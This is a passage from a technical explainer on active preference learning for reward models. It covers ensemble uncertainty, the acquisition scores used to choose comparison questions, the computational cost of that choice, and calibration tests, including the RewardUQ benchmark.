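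A different weakness of ordinary ensembles is that their members can make similar predictions about outcomes unlike any in the data, because similar networks trained in the same way tend to generalise alike. To fix this, Osband and colleagues give each member a fixed random network, called a prior network, and train a second network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members then make similar predictions where there is plenty of data and different ones elsewhere, because their prior networks differ.

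This procedure gives exact posterior samples for linear models with Gaussian noise. Suppose there is one weight, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the person gives a rating of 2 with a noise variance of 1. The exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. To draw a sample, the program picks a random value $a$ from the prior, adds random noise to the rating to get $\tilde{y}$, and finds the weight that minimises

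$$(\tilde{y} - w)^2 + (a - w)^2$$

The solution is $(\tilde{y} + a)/2$, which has mean 1 and variance $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$, as required. Without the noise on the rating, the variance would be only 0.25. If $a$ were also zero for every member, all members would give exactly 1.

The result is only approximate for comparisons, because their noise isn't Gaussian. In the earlier balcony example, a person chose the flat with a balcony all five times, and the value of a balcony had a prior standard deviation of 3.

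| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.43 | 1.76 |
| Ordinary ensemble, with the same prior penalty for every member | 2.74 | 0 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 3.00 | 1.11 |

The members of the ordinary ensemble all agree, because the loss has a single minimum and they all converge to it. Random priors restore most, but not all, of the spread. Training each member on a different random selection of the answers is another common way to create variety, but it would not help here because all five answers are the same.

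### Efficient exploration with a 9-billion-parameter model

An *epistemic neural network* is a network with an additional input that selects one of many possible reward functions. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used one at Google DeepMind to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. Their reward model has one large backbone and many small networks, called heads, that turn its embedding into a reward. One head gives the best single estimate, $r_0$. The others form 100 pairs, each with a fixed prior network $p_k$ and a trained difference network $d_k$. Ensemble member $k$ gives an answer $x$ the reward

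$$r_k(x) = r_0(x) + p_k(x) + d_k(x)$$

The heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters, whereas 100 full copies would have 900 billion parameters.

For each prompt, the language model writes 16 candidate responses, which make 120 pairs. The program calculates the probability of each choice under all 100 members and asks about the pair whose probability varies most across them. The backbone processes each response only once, so most of the additional computation is in the small heads. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

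After every 64 answers, the program updates the backbone and the main head. It then freezes the backbone and trains each difference network separately. The prior networks never change. This puts all the uncertainty in the heads, so, as in the court-case example, the ensemble can't show uncertainty about anything the embedding omits. Asghari and colleagues list representing uncertainty deeper in the model as future work.

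This system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard offline training with 200,000, a measured gain in label efficiency of more than ten times. Asghari and colleagues say earlier studies reported gains of two to five times.

The widely quoted figure of 1,000 is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate against the original model with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

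where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. They project that a million labels would match a billion labels of offline training, which is 5,000 times as much data as the offline experiment used. The projection depends heavily on the fitted exponents. To go from a gain of ten at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain would be about 230. The curve also assumes that the win rate will eventually approach 100%.

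### How much of the gain came from uncertainty

The tenfold gain combines two changes. Offline training collects all its comparisons using responses from the original language model, then trains the reward model, then the language model. Asghari and colleagues' system instead updates both models after every batch of 64 labels, so later comparisons are between better responses. This online training used to collapse after a certain number of batches. They prevented that by adding a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to the signal that determines how strongly the language model's training reinforces a response.

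To separate the two effects, Asghari and colleagues also tested online training without the ensemble. This version also generated 16 responses, but asked about two chosen at random. Comparing it with offline training shows the effect of training online, and comparing it with the full system shows the effect of choosing questions by uncertainty. Both steps improved the win rate, and the reported gain of more than ten times combines them, so it should not all be attributed to the ensemble. The full system also had a more complex main head, although they found that this did not improve the other versions.

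All the labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each response a reward and drew its choices from the Bradley–Terry model, the same model the learner assumed. The simulator also calculated the final win rates. Real people disagree, get tired, and may judge a response partly by its length or position on the screen. The experiment shows that uncertainty can be useful in a model of this size, but the gain with human judges could be much smaller.

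Melikidze and colleagues used the same basic design of small heads on a frozen backbone, but chose questions differently. Their best methods picked pairs in which one answer could plausibly be much better than the other. These methods beat a rule that picked the most uncertain pair. Both used the same kind of belief, so a good estimate of uncertainty is evidently not enough without a suitable way of using it.

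### Whether disagreement is a Bayesian posterior

Sceptics see an ensemble as a useful trick with no clear connection to Bayes' rule, because training looks for the best fit instead of sampling. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) therefore describes the members of an ordinary ensemble as peaks of the posterior, not samples from it, but makes an exception for linear models. The exception holds only if the members keep some of the randomness from their starting points, and the shared penalty in the balcony example removes that randomness.

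*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) starts from the same description but calls ensembles approximately Bayesian, with a few spikes at the posterior's peaks replacing the full distribution. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) objects that the reliability of such an approximation is hard to judge in practice. It also notes that random priors usually rely on a linear model of the data, which is unrealistic for deep networks and for classification. The classification objection applies to preference learning when the model predicts which of two outcomes a person will choose.

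Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, make the much stronger claim that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data. Suppose several parameter settings fit the data equally well, and no other setting fits better. A prior confined to these settings gives the data the highest possible probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each setting by the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. If the prior gives equal weight to 100 such settings, Bayesian averaging makes the same predictions as an ensemble with those settings as its 100 members.

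The proof is correct, but it does little to justify using ensembles for active learning, because it holds for any weights on the best-fitting parameter settings and can't identify the right ones. If 80 of 100 members prefer answer A, that 80% may only reflect how often training ends at that kind of solution. The prior also changes with the data. Under a fixed prior, a new preference judgment would change the weights of the existing members, as in a particle filter. Retraining the ensemble instead moves the members to new settings, which amounts to choosing a new prior after each judgment.

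The theorem also assumes that a best fit exists. If some reward function in the family agrees with every answer, doubling its rewards always improves the fit under the Bradley–Terry model, so there is no best setting of the weights unless the program limits their size. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recognise that such a limit is one way to meet the assumption. How much the ensemble disagrees then depends partly on the limit, which the designer may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

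A system only needs to rank the available pairs to choose a question, so it can still ask good questions if all its uncertainty estimates are half as large as they should be. Deciding when to stop requires more than a ranking, because an overconfident ensemble will stop too early even if it ranks the questions well.

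## Choosing the next question without scoring every pair

Choosing a question can take far more computation than learning from the answer. If the belief consists of 100 posterior samples, reweighting them after an answer takes 100 likelihood evaluations. To choose the next question by scoring all 127,765 pairs in the housing data, the learner has to consider what each possible answer to each pair would reveal. The amount of computation depends on how many pairs the learner considers and on its acquisition score, the number it uses to rate how useful a question is likely to be.

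### Four acquisition scores

*Volume removal* is the share of the belief that an answer is expected to eliminate, before Bayes' rule rescales what is left. For a query $Q$ it equals

$$1 - \sum_y P(y \mid Q)^2$$

where $P(y \mid Q)$ is the probability of answer $y$, averaged over the belief. The score is highest when the learner has no idea what the person will say.

*Information gain* also takes into account how unsure the person will be. The obvious way to calculate it is to update the belief for each possible answer and measure the remaining uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues use an equivalent form that needs no trial updates:

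$$I(w; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(y \mid w, Q)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function. With $M$ posterior samples, let $p_m$ be the probability that the person picks the first option if sample $m$ is correct. The estimate is then

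$$I \approx h\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*Disagreement* is the spread of the $p_m$, for example their standard deviation. Despite its name, "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", a common method for neural networks, uses information gain instead.

*Expected value of information* (EVOI) is the expected improvement in the final recommendation:

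$$\text{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[R(x) \mid y, Q] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[R(x)]$$

The three-candidate example shows how the scores differ. The candidates are equally likely and give outcomes A, B and C rewards of (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). For "A or B?", the probabilities of answering A are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.269 under the three candidates. Their average is 0.423, which has an entropy of 0.983 bits. The entropy under each candidate is 0.840 bits, so the information gain is 0.983 − 0.840, or about 0.14 bits. For "A or C?", the probabilities are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.731. The entropy of their average is also 0.983 bits, but the entropies under the individual candidates average 0.631 bits, so the gain is 0.35 bits.

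| Query | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Disagreement | EVOI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.488 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.064 |
| A or C | 0.488 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| B or C | 0.468 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.075 |
| A or an identical copy of A | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal gives "A or B?" and "A or C?" the same score, because the learner is equally unsure about both answers. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options always maximises this score, even though the answer would reveal nothing. They conclude that volume removal worked in earlier studies only because the search usually got stuck at a more useful question.

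Even when the options differ, volume removal tends to pick ones that are hard to tell apart. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' examples, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated tasks and in studies where each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method. Learning was faster with information gain, and people gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

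### The cost of a full search

With 100 posterior samples, scoring every pair in the housing data by information gain takes about 12.8 million likelihood evaluations after each answer, which a modern computer can do in about a second.

EVOI takes more work to compute because each possible answer could change which of the 506 items is best. Vendrov et al. estimate that scoring one query takes about $Nmk^2$ steps for $N$ items, $m$ samples and $k$ options. With 100 samples, that is 202,400 steps for each housing pair and about 26 billion for all pairs.

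The simplest way to reduce computation is to score a random sample of pairs. A learner that draws 500 pairs at random has a 99.3% chance of including at least one from the top 1%, and scoring them takes only 50,000 likelihood evaluations. The number of pairs needed for a given chance doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue. However, a question in the top 1% may still be much worse than the best one if good questions are very rare.

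### Comparing items with the current favourite

A recommender system can shorten the list less randomly by making every question include the item that currently looks best. With 20 items, this leaves 19 pairs instead of 190. Guo and Sanner timed several rules on a catalogue of this size.

| Rule | Time per question |
|---|---|
| EVOI for all 190 pairs | 10.4 seconds |
| EVOI for the 19 pairs that include the current best item | 1.0 second |
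| A simpler score for the same 19 pairs | 2 milliseconds |
| The two items with the highest expected rewards | 1 millisecond |
| Two random items | 0.1 milliseconds |

The restriction lost very little, because from the third question onwards the full search always chose a pair that included the current best item. The rules based on value of information had the lowest average loss, and the restricted search was among the best on all three datasets. But Guo and Sanner ran the full search only on the 20-item catalogue, so they could not check whether the two searches would agree on the larger datasets.

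The 2-millisecond rule is so fast because it makes no trial belief updates. It asks about the rival $x$ with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; R(x) - r^*\right)\right]$$

where $r^*$ is the expected reward of the current best item. Suppose $r^*$ is 10. A rival with an expected reward of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 0.76, while one with an expected reward of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores only 0.04. The rule prefers the first rival because it has a better chance of turning out to be much better than the current favourite.

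The restricted search can still be too slow with a larger catalogue. At 55 milliseconds per pair, the 505 housing pairs that include the current favourite would take about 28 seconds, and Guo and Sanner say that users won't wait more than a few seconds. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns of a second risk, that a system that always asks about its current best solution may get stuck at a local optimum and never discover that something quite different would be better.

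### Choosing several questions at once

Choosing a batch of questions lets the learner run its sampler and its search once for several answers. Several people can also answer at the same time, which matters when a company collects thousands of labels for a chatbot. But the learner can't use answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose later ones. If it takes the ten highest-scoring pairs, it may get ten nearly identical questions.

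Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories once and stored their feature differences. For each batch, they narrowed the 200 highest-scoring pairs to ten. Their best method, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar remaining pairs and discards the one with the lower score. Depending on the task, the average time per question fell from 79–189 seconds to about 4–6 seconds.

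Some of this saving comes from the batch methods picking questions from a stored pool, while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of trajectories. In a simple simulated system, the one-at-a-time method learned more per question than the batch methods, among which successive elimination did best. The one-at-a-time method did poorly in two of the other five tasks, and Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its search got stuck.

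They also prove a limit on how many extra questions batching can require. Successive elimination never discards the highest-scoring pair, so each batch of ten includes the question that the learner would have asked without batching. In the worst case, the other nine are useless and the learner needs ten times as many questions. In practice, the increase should be much smaller.

Preference data for language models has another source of repetition, because one prompt can have many pairs of answers. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) chose from about 93,000 pairs of summaries, which covered only about 14,000 Reddit posts. When they selected batches by information gain alone, about 30% of the prompts in a typical batch were duplicates, and the method did no better than random selection.

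Their solution, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

$$\text{score} = \text{information gain} + \beta \times \text{variety of the prompts chosen so far}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ sets the weight given to variety. The program measures variety in the space of prompt embeddings and favours prompts far from those already chosen. It calculates the embeddings and the distances between them in advance, so adding a pair to the batch only requires updating some counts. It doesn't update the information gains until the people have answered the whole batch.

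BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which were unlike its training data. These results are more convincing than most in this field because real people provided the labels. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues caution that the variety term could also favour nonsensical prompts, which may lie far from everything else in the embedding space.

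### Constructing a question directly

With a million items, scanning the catalogue even once for each trial question is slow. Vendrov et al. therefore treat the items in a question as points that can be anywhere in the embedding space, including where no real item exists. EVOI then changes smoothly as the points move, so the program can improve the question by gradient ascent.

The result usually describes two imaginary items, so the program works out which real item it would recommend after each possible answer and asks the person to compare those. An earlier theorem by Viappiani and Boutilier shows that this replacement never lowers the EVOI if people answer without error, and that any loss is bounded if they sometimes make mistakes. Using the real items nearest to the imaginary ones instead can make the question uninformative, because they may differ only in some unimportant way.

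| Items and samples | Discrete greedy search | Gradient method, more accurate version | Gradient method, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 films, 943 samples | 0.01 s | 2.56 s | 0.88 s |
| 1,000,000 books, 100 samples | 0.77 s | 2.54 s | 0.85 s |
| 1,000,000 books, 500 samples | 4.26 s | 2.96 s | 0.94 s |

Vendrov et al. report that an exhaustive search of the film pairs takes more than a day. The greedy search is much quicker because it builds a question one item at a time, adding whichever item helps most. For comparisons of two items, the gradient method is faster than the greedy search only when there are very many items and samples. Its advantage is larger when people choose from five items. On the largest problem of that kind, the greedy search took 17.6 seconds and the gradient methods took one to three seconds.

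The gradient methods are faster but can choose worse questions. With 200,000 books, their first question had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods. Their results also depended heavily on where the search started, and the favourite items of randomly sampled users were much better starting points than random ones.

With a Gaussian belief, a learner can construct a question with almost no search. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that each person has an ideal point in the embedding space and prefers items closer to it. Their method, Info-Synth, places the two options on opposite sides of the current best estimate, along the direction in which the belief is most uncertain, and searches only for the distance between them. Info-Synth optimises the two entropy terms in turn, so it may miss the pair with the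 highest information gain.

The distance matters because Nadagouda and colleagues assume that very different items are as hard to compare as nearly identical ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, difficulty depends only on the difference in reward, so comparing a good opera with a bad sandwich should be easy. If their assumption holds for people, standard information gain will sometimes select questions that should be easy under the model but that people find confusing.

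A robot controller can often use the constructed settings directly, but a shop has to find real products that resemble them. Info-Synth can find them using a distance that reflects how much information each change would lose. It still measures this distance for every pair, but it calculates the full information gain only for the closest ones. With 100 samples, ten dimensions and the closest 1% of the housing pairs, this takes about 14 million operations instead of 128 million. This advantage disappears once the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples. Nadagouda and colleagues offer a different filter for high-dimensional data.

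### Learning only what affects behaviour

Information gain weights uncertainty about every reward parameter equally, even though some parameters may never affect a decision. If all the flats within a tenant's budget lack a garage, a question about garages could provide one full bit of information without changing which flat is best.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food. The robot has time for four steps and could ask a person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The two routes that might be best both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn.

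Their method, IDRL, first draws several reward functions from the belief and finds a good policy for each one. It then picks the two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. Finally, it chooses the question that provides the most information about this difference:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\; y \mid Q\big)$$

where $G(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to collect. With a Gaussian belief and Gaussian noise in the answers, this is the question that leaves the smallest variance in the difference, which the program can calculate exactly.

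In two simulated tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows how far each policy learned after 20 questions fell short of one trained on the true reward.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

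IDRL's reward functions were accurate enough where it mattered for the task, though not necessarily more accurate overall. This experiment asked for numerical ratings of short clips, so its results do not show the same advantage for comparisons. With comparisons in a driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On a set of standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it was better on average but worse than random selection on a few tasks.

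IDRL also requires planning, which comparisons had removed from the belief update. In the corridor experiments, IDRL took about 40 hours, while the other methods took two to three. Updating the policies only once cut the time to 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one. The extra computation is worthwhile if a busy surgeon is answering the questions, but probably not if inexpensive crowd workers are. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward function learned for one environment may not work well in another.

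Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid planning for every sampled reward function. The designer chooses a measure $f(w, w')$ of how similarly two reward functions behave, such as whether they rank a set of trajectories in the same way. The learner then asks the question after which the remaining candidates should be most alike:

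$$\arg\max_Q \sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[P(y \mid Q, w)\,P(y \mid Q, w')\,f(w, w')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[P(y \mid Q, w)\right]}$$

All the expectations use the current belief, so one set of posterior samples is enough for every question. With 100 samples there are 10,000 combinations of $w$ and $w'$, and the program calculates their similarities once after each answer. Scoring every housing pair then takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. That is around 200 times the number of likelihood evaluations for information gain, but a modern computer can do it in seconds.

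The trajectories that define $f$ can come from wherever the robot will eventually work. In one experiment, the learner used questions about one robot arm's movements to learn a reward function for feeding a patient with a different arm. In another, it used comments from a pet forum to learn a measure of writing quality for a philosophy forum. The behaviour-based scores beat information gain in both experiments and in a synthetic test. However, the simulated people in the forum experiment had randomly generated linear preferences, so the result gives little evidence about whether real readers judge the two forums by the same standards. Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to large neural networks for future work.

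*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the same idea to medical decisions. Clinicians compare possible combinations of patient outcomes. The score measures how much an answer would reveal about a treatment's average effect on the patients who might receive it, as judged by the clinicians' preferences. Learning details of those preferences that don't affect the estimate adds nothing to the score.

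Merker and colleagues keep the ordinary information-gain formula but change the model of how people answer, giving each feature its own $\beta$ to describe how strongly it influences a particular answer. The robot can make questions about uncertain features more informative by directing a person's attention to those features, and it then selects those questions by their information gain.

### Looking one question ahead

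All these scores are computed for one question at a time, so they can undervalue questions whose answers are useful only in combination. Suppose flat X is worth five points if a tenant likes lively streets and another five if they like top floors. Each preference has a 50% chance, so X's expected reward is five points. Flat Y is worth eight points regardless. Learning that the tenant likes lively streets would raise X's expected reward to only 7.5, still below Y's, and the same is true for top floors. Neither answer alone would change the recommendation, so both questions have an EVOI of zero, and a system that stops at zero would recommend Y without asking either.

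But the tenant likes both with probability 0.25, in which case X is worth ten. Asking both questions therefore raises the expected reward by 0.25 × 2, or half a point. Choosing questions by information gain would not lead to stopping here, because each question provides one bit if the tenant answers without error.

Vendrov et al. saw a milder version of this problem. On the film data, exhaustive EVOI search reduced the loss most with its first two questions but needed six to cut it to about a tenth of its original size. A much simpler method needed five. It draws two reward functions from the belief, finds the best film under each, and asks the person to compare them, without scoring any pairs. The difference of one question is small, but the exhaustive search took more than a day.

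Planning further ahead quickly becomes impractical. For the housing data, looking two questions ahead means considering 127,765 first questions, two answers to each, and 127,765 second questions, or about 33 billion combinations. Wang and colleagues' method simulates only some of the possible sequences.

There are theoretical reasons to expect one-step selection to work reasonably well, but they are weaker for information gain. Bıyık and colleagues argue that one-step selection comes close to the best sequence of questions if it is allowed somewhat more questions. Their proof relies on submodularity, which means roughly that a question adds less information when the learner has already asked others. This property applies to a set of questions fixed in advance, whereas an active learner chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Ellis and colleagues report that no guarantee is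 known for information gain in that setting. Volume removal has a guarantee there, but it favors questions with identical options.

### Guarantees that depend on the problem

Until recently, most guarantees for active preference learning were for the worst case, so they were no stronger for easy problems than for hard ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the first bound on the number of labels that depends on the particular problem. The bound assumes a fixed collection of pairs and a linear reward, with the goal of predicting the better option in every pair.

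Their starting point is that a large uncertainty is harmless if it doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose the estimated reward difference for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another pair it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the learner already knows which option is better. Many existing methods would ask about the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the largest

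$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{width} - \lvert\text{estimated difference}\rvert$$

where the width is the "give or take" figure. This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the learner asks about the second.

The new rule can save many labels when a few pairs are much closer in reward than the rest. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each depending on its own weight, and the true reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A method that chooses questions only by width divides them almost evenly among the pairs and needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The new rule drops the easy pairs and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is about 200 labels instead of 10,000.

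Zhao and Jun's general guarantee applies to a more complicated algorithm, which first collects some labels and then repeatedly recalculates how to divide its questions among the unresolved pairs. They also prove a lower bound for all reliable methods. The main problem-dependent term in their guarantee matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and a factor that grows with the largest reward difference.

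The remaining terms are too large for the guarantee to be practical. With ten weights, 1,000 pairs, reward differences of up to two points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 8 million labels for the initial stage alone. Zhao and Jun therefore used the simple rule for real data, testing it on Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless chatbot answers, with 50 questions asked at a time. The rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives, including one that selected the pairs closest to a tie and one based only on overall uncertainty.

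Their advice to concentrate on close calls differs from Bıyık and colleagues' advice to ask easy questions because the two have different goals. If a learner must get every pair right, a near tie matters as much as any other pair, but takes many answers to resolve. When two options truly differ by 0.1 points, people choose the better one only 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing that from a coin toss takes about 1,500 independent answers. If the learner only has to recommend something good, choosing the wrong option from that pair would lose only 0.1 points, so it would be better to use the 1,500 answers on other questions.

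## Testing whether the approximate belief is good enough

Every approximation changes the belief a little, and a designer needs to know whether the changes matter. The quickest check is to compare the approximation with an exact posterior on a tiny problem. Tests on held-out answers, complete learning sessions and final decisions take longer but are closer to what the designer cares about. Running the checks in that order makes sense because a fault is easier to trace in a problem with two weights than in a trained chatbot.

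### Comparison with an exact posterior

With one or two reward weights, a program can calculate the posterior on a fine grid and compare it with the approximate method's result on the same answers. The comparison should cover the numbers the system will use as well as the mean and standard deviation. In the earlier balcony example, the person chose the flat with a balcony all five times. The table shows the next prediction under each belief.

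| Belief | Next answer favours the balcony | Person dislikes balconies | Balcony is worth more than 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 92% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Moment matching | 93% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Laplace | 88% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Variational Gaussian | 92% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the decision it is used for. All three Gaussians assign too little probability to a very high value for a balcony and too much to a dislike of balconies. A system deciding how much extra rent a balcony justifies would therefore stop asking questions too early, while one deciding whether to recommend a balcony at all would ask for longer than necessary.

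An approximate belief is good enough for choosing questions if the questions it selects provide nearly as much information, under the exact posterior, as the best ones. In the three-candidate example, the best first question provided 0.35 bits and the worst 0.14. An approximation that picked the worst question would get 60% less information than it could have, even if its predictions looked reasonable.

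Simulation extends this check to problems too large for a grid. The designer draws a reward function from the prior, simulates answers from it, runs the approximate update, and records whether the belief's 90% range contains the true value. Over many repetitions, ranges from an exact posterior contain the true value 90% of the time. If the posterior is Gaussian and the approximation has the right centre but a standard deviation 17% too small, this figure falls to 83%. If the standard deviation is half the correct size, it falls to 59%.

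Detecting a wrong model of the person requires real answers. Neither version of the test can do it, because the exact and approximate posteriors use the same likelihood, which also generates the simulated answers.

### Calibration on held-out comparisons

A system is calibrated if the answers it predicts with 90% probability occur about 90% of the time. To test this, the designer withholds some comparisons from training and sorts the predictions for them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between prediction and outcome:

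$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - p_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$, $p_m$ is their average predicted probability, and $f_m$ is the fraction that came true.

Suppose one bin contains 100 predictions of 0.9 and 75 of them come true, a gap of 0.15. If the test has 1,000 predictions and the other bins are perfect, the ECE is only 0.015, which is a reason to look at the bins separately. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the true rate were 90%, the observed rate would typically vary by only 3 percentage points. With ten predictions in the bin, it would vary by 9 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of miscalibration.

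The held-out pairs should be a random sample of the comparisons the system will face. Actively chosen pairs are unsuitable because the system picked them for being unusual. Each comparison also has to be included in both orders, as in *RewardUQ*. Preference datasets often list the preferred answer first, and without reversed copies the first answer would win every comparison in such a dataset.

A low ECE is not enough, because with the reversed copies included, a useless model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. The Brier score can be used to identify such a model. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25, while perfect predictions give zero.

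Calibration on single answers also fails to distinguish noisy answers from uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose that in one belief every posterior sample gives option A a 60% chance of being chosen, while in another half the samples give it 95% and half give it 25%. Both beliefs predict 60% and can be calibrated, but only the second makes the question worth asking. Testing pairs of answers can distinguish them, because two answers to this question that are independent given the reward function would agree 52% of the time under the first belief and 76.5% under the second. Closely related questions are more practical than exact repeats, since people remember what they said. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on single answers and suggest evaluating joint predictions next.

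### Four kinds of uncertainty in *RewardUQ*

*RewardUQ* applied measures like these to reward models for chatbots and compared four common methods.

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on one frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 separately trained sets of low-rank adapters | 4 billion |
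| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer of a DPO-trained model | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation over the final weights, without curvature factors | 32 billion |

The smallest models had 0.6 billion parameters. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models and others from Skywork reward models, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Each method was then trained on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, Skywork, with 77,000, or Tulu 3, with 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, a separate collection covering chat, safety and reasoning.

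Each method gives an answer a range of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers do not overlap. With $T$ correct predictions, $F$ wrong ones, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ confident predictions among them, the ranking score is

$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{C_T}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{C_F}{F + \alpha T}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on the share of confident predictions in each group. At $\alpha = 1$, it is the share of all test predictions that are confident and correct minus the share that are confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$.

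Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 400 of them confidently, and 40 of its 200 mistakes are confident. Its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37. With narrower ranges, it might have 600 confident successes and 120 confident mistakes. The score would rise slightly, to 0.38, but the share of confident predictions that are wrong would grow from 9% to 17%. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing questions, but not for deciding when to stop. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its score involves such trade-offs.

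No method scored highest in every setting. The Bayesian linear head did in most, but it trailed the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than most other choices. Both methods with a frozen language model improved a great deal when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters or dropout, which can change the embeddings. This would make sense if a general-purpose model's embeddings leave out some of what makes an answer good. However, the two kinds of starting model didn't use equal numbers of labels, because the Skywork models had already been trained on those 26 million pairs.

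The ranking score improved less and less as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to the larger models' greater overconfidence. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but they were also slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. Calibration was otherwise similar across methods, with an expected calibration error (ECE) usually below 0.10.

A separate measure, the expected bound calibration error, counts only success rates that fall outside the predicted range of probabilities. If the average upper limit in a bin is 0.9, a success rate of 0.75 adds nothing and a rate of 0.95 adds 0.05. The measure never penalizes very wide ranges. The error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. The width of the ranges was partly a design choice. They extended two standard deviations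 on either side for the ensemble of heads and dropout, but only half of one for the linear head.

*RewardUQ* did not test any of the methods in an active learning loop, because it aimed to assess the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of training a chatbot. Its ranking therefore doesn't show which method would choose the best questions. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE on the one robot task where Zhou and Biyik measured calibration, but across their full set of tasks, an ensemble benefited much more than PreferenceEKF did from choosing its questions.

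### Active and random questions

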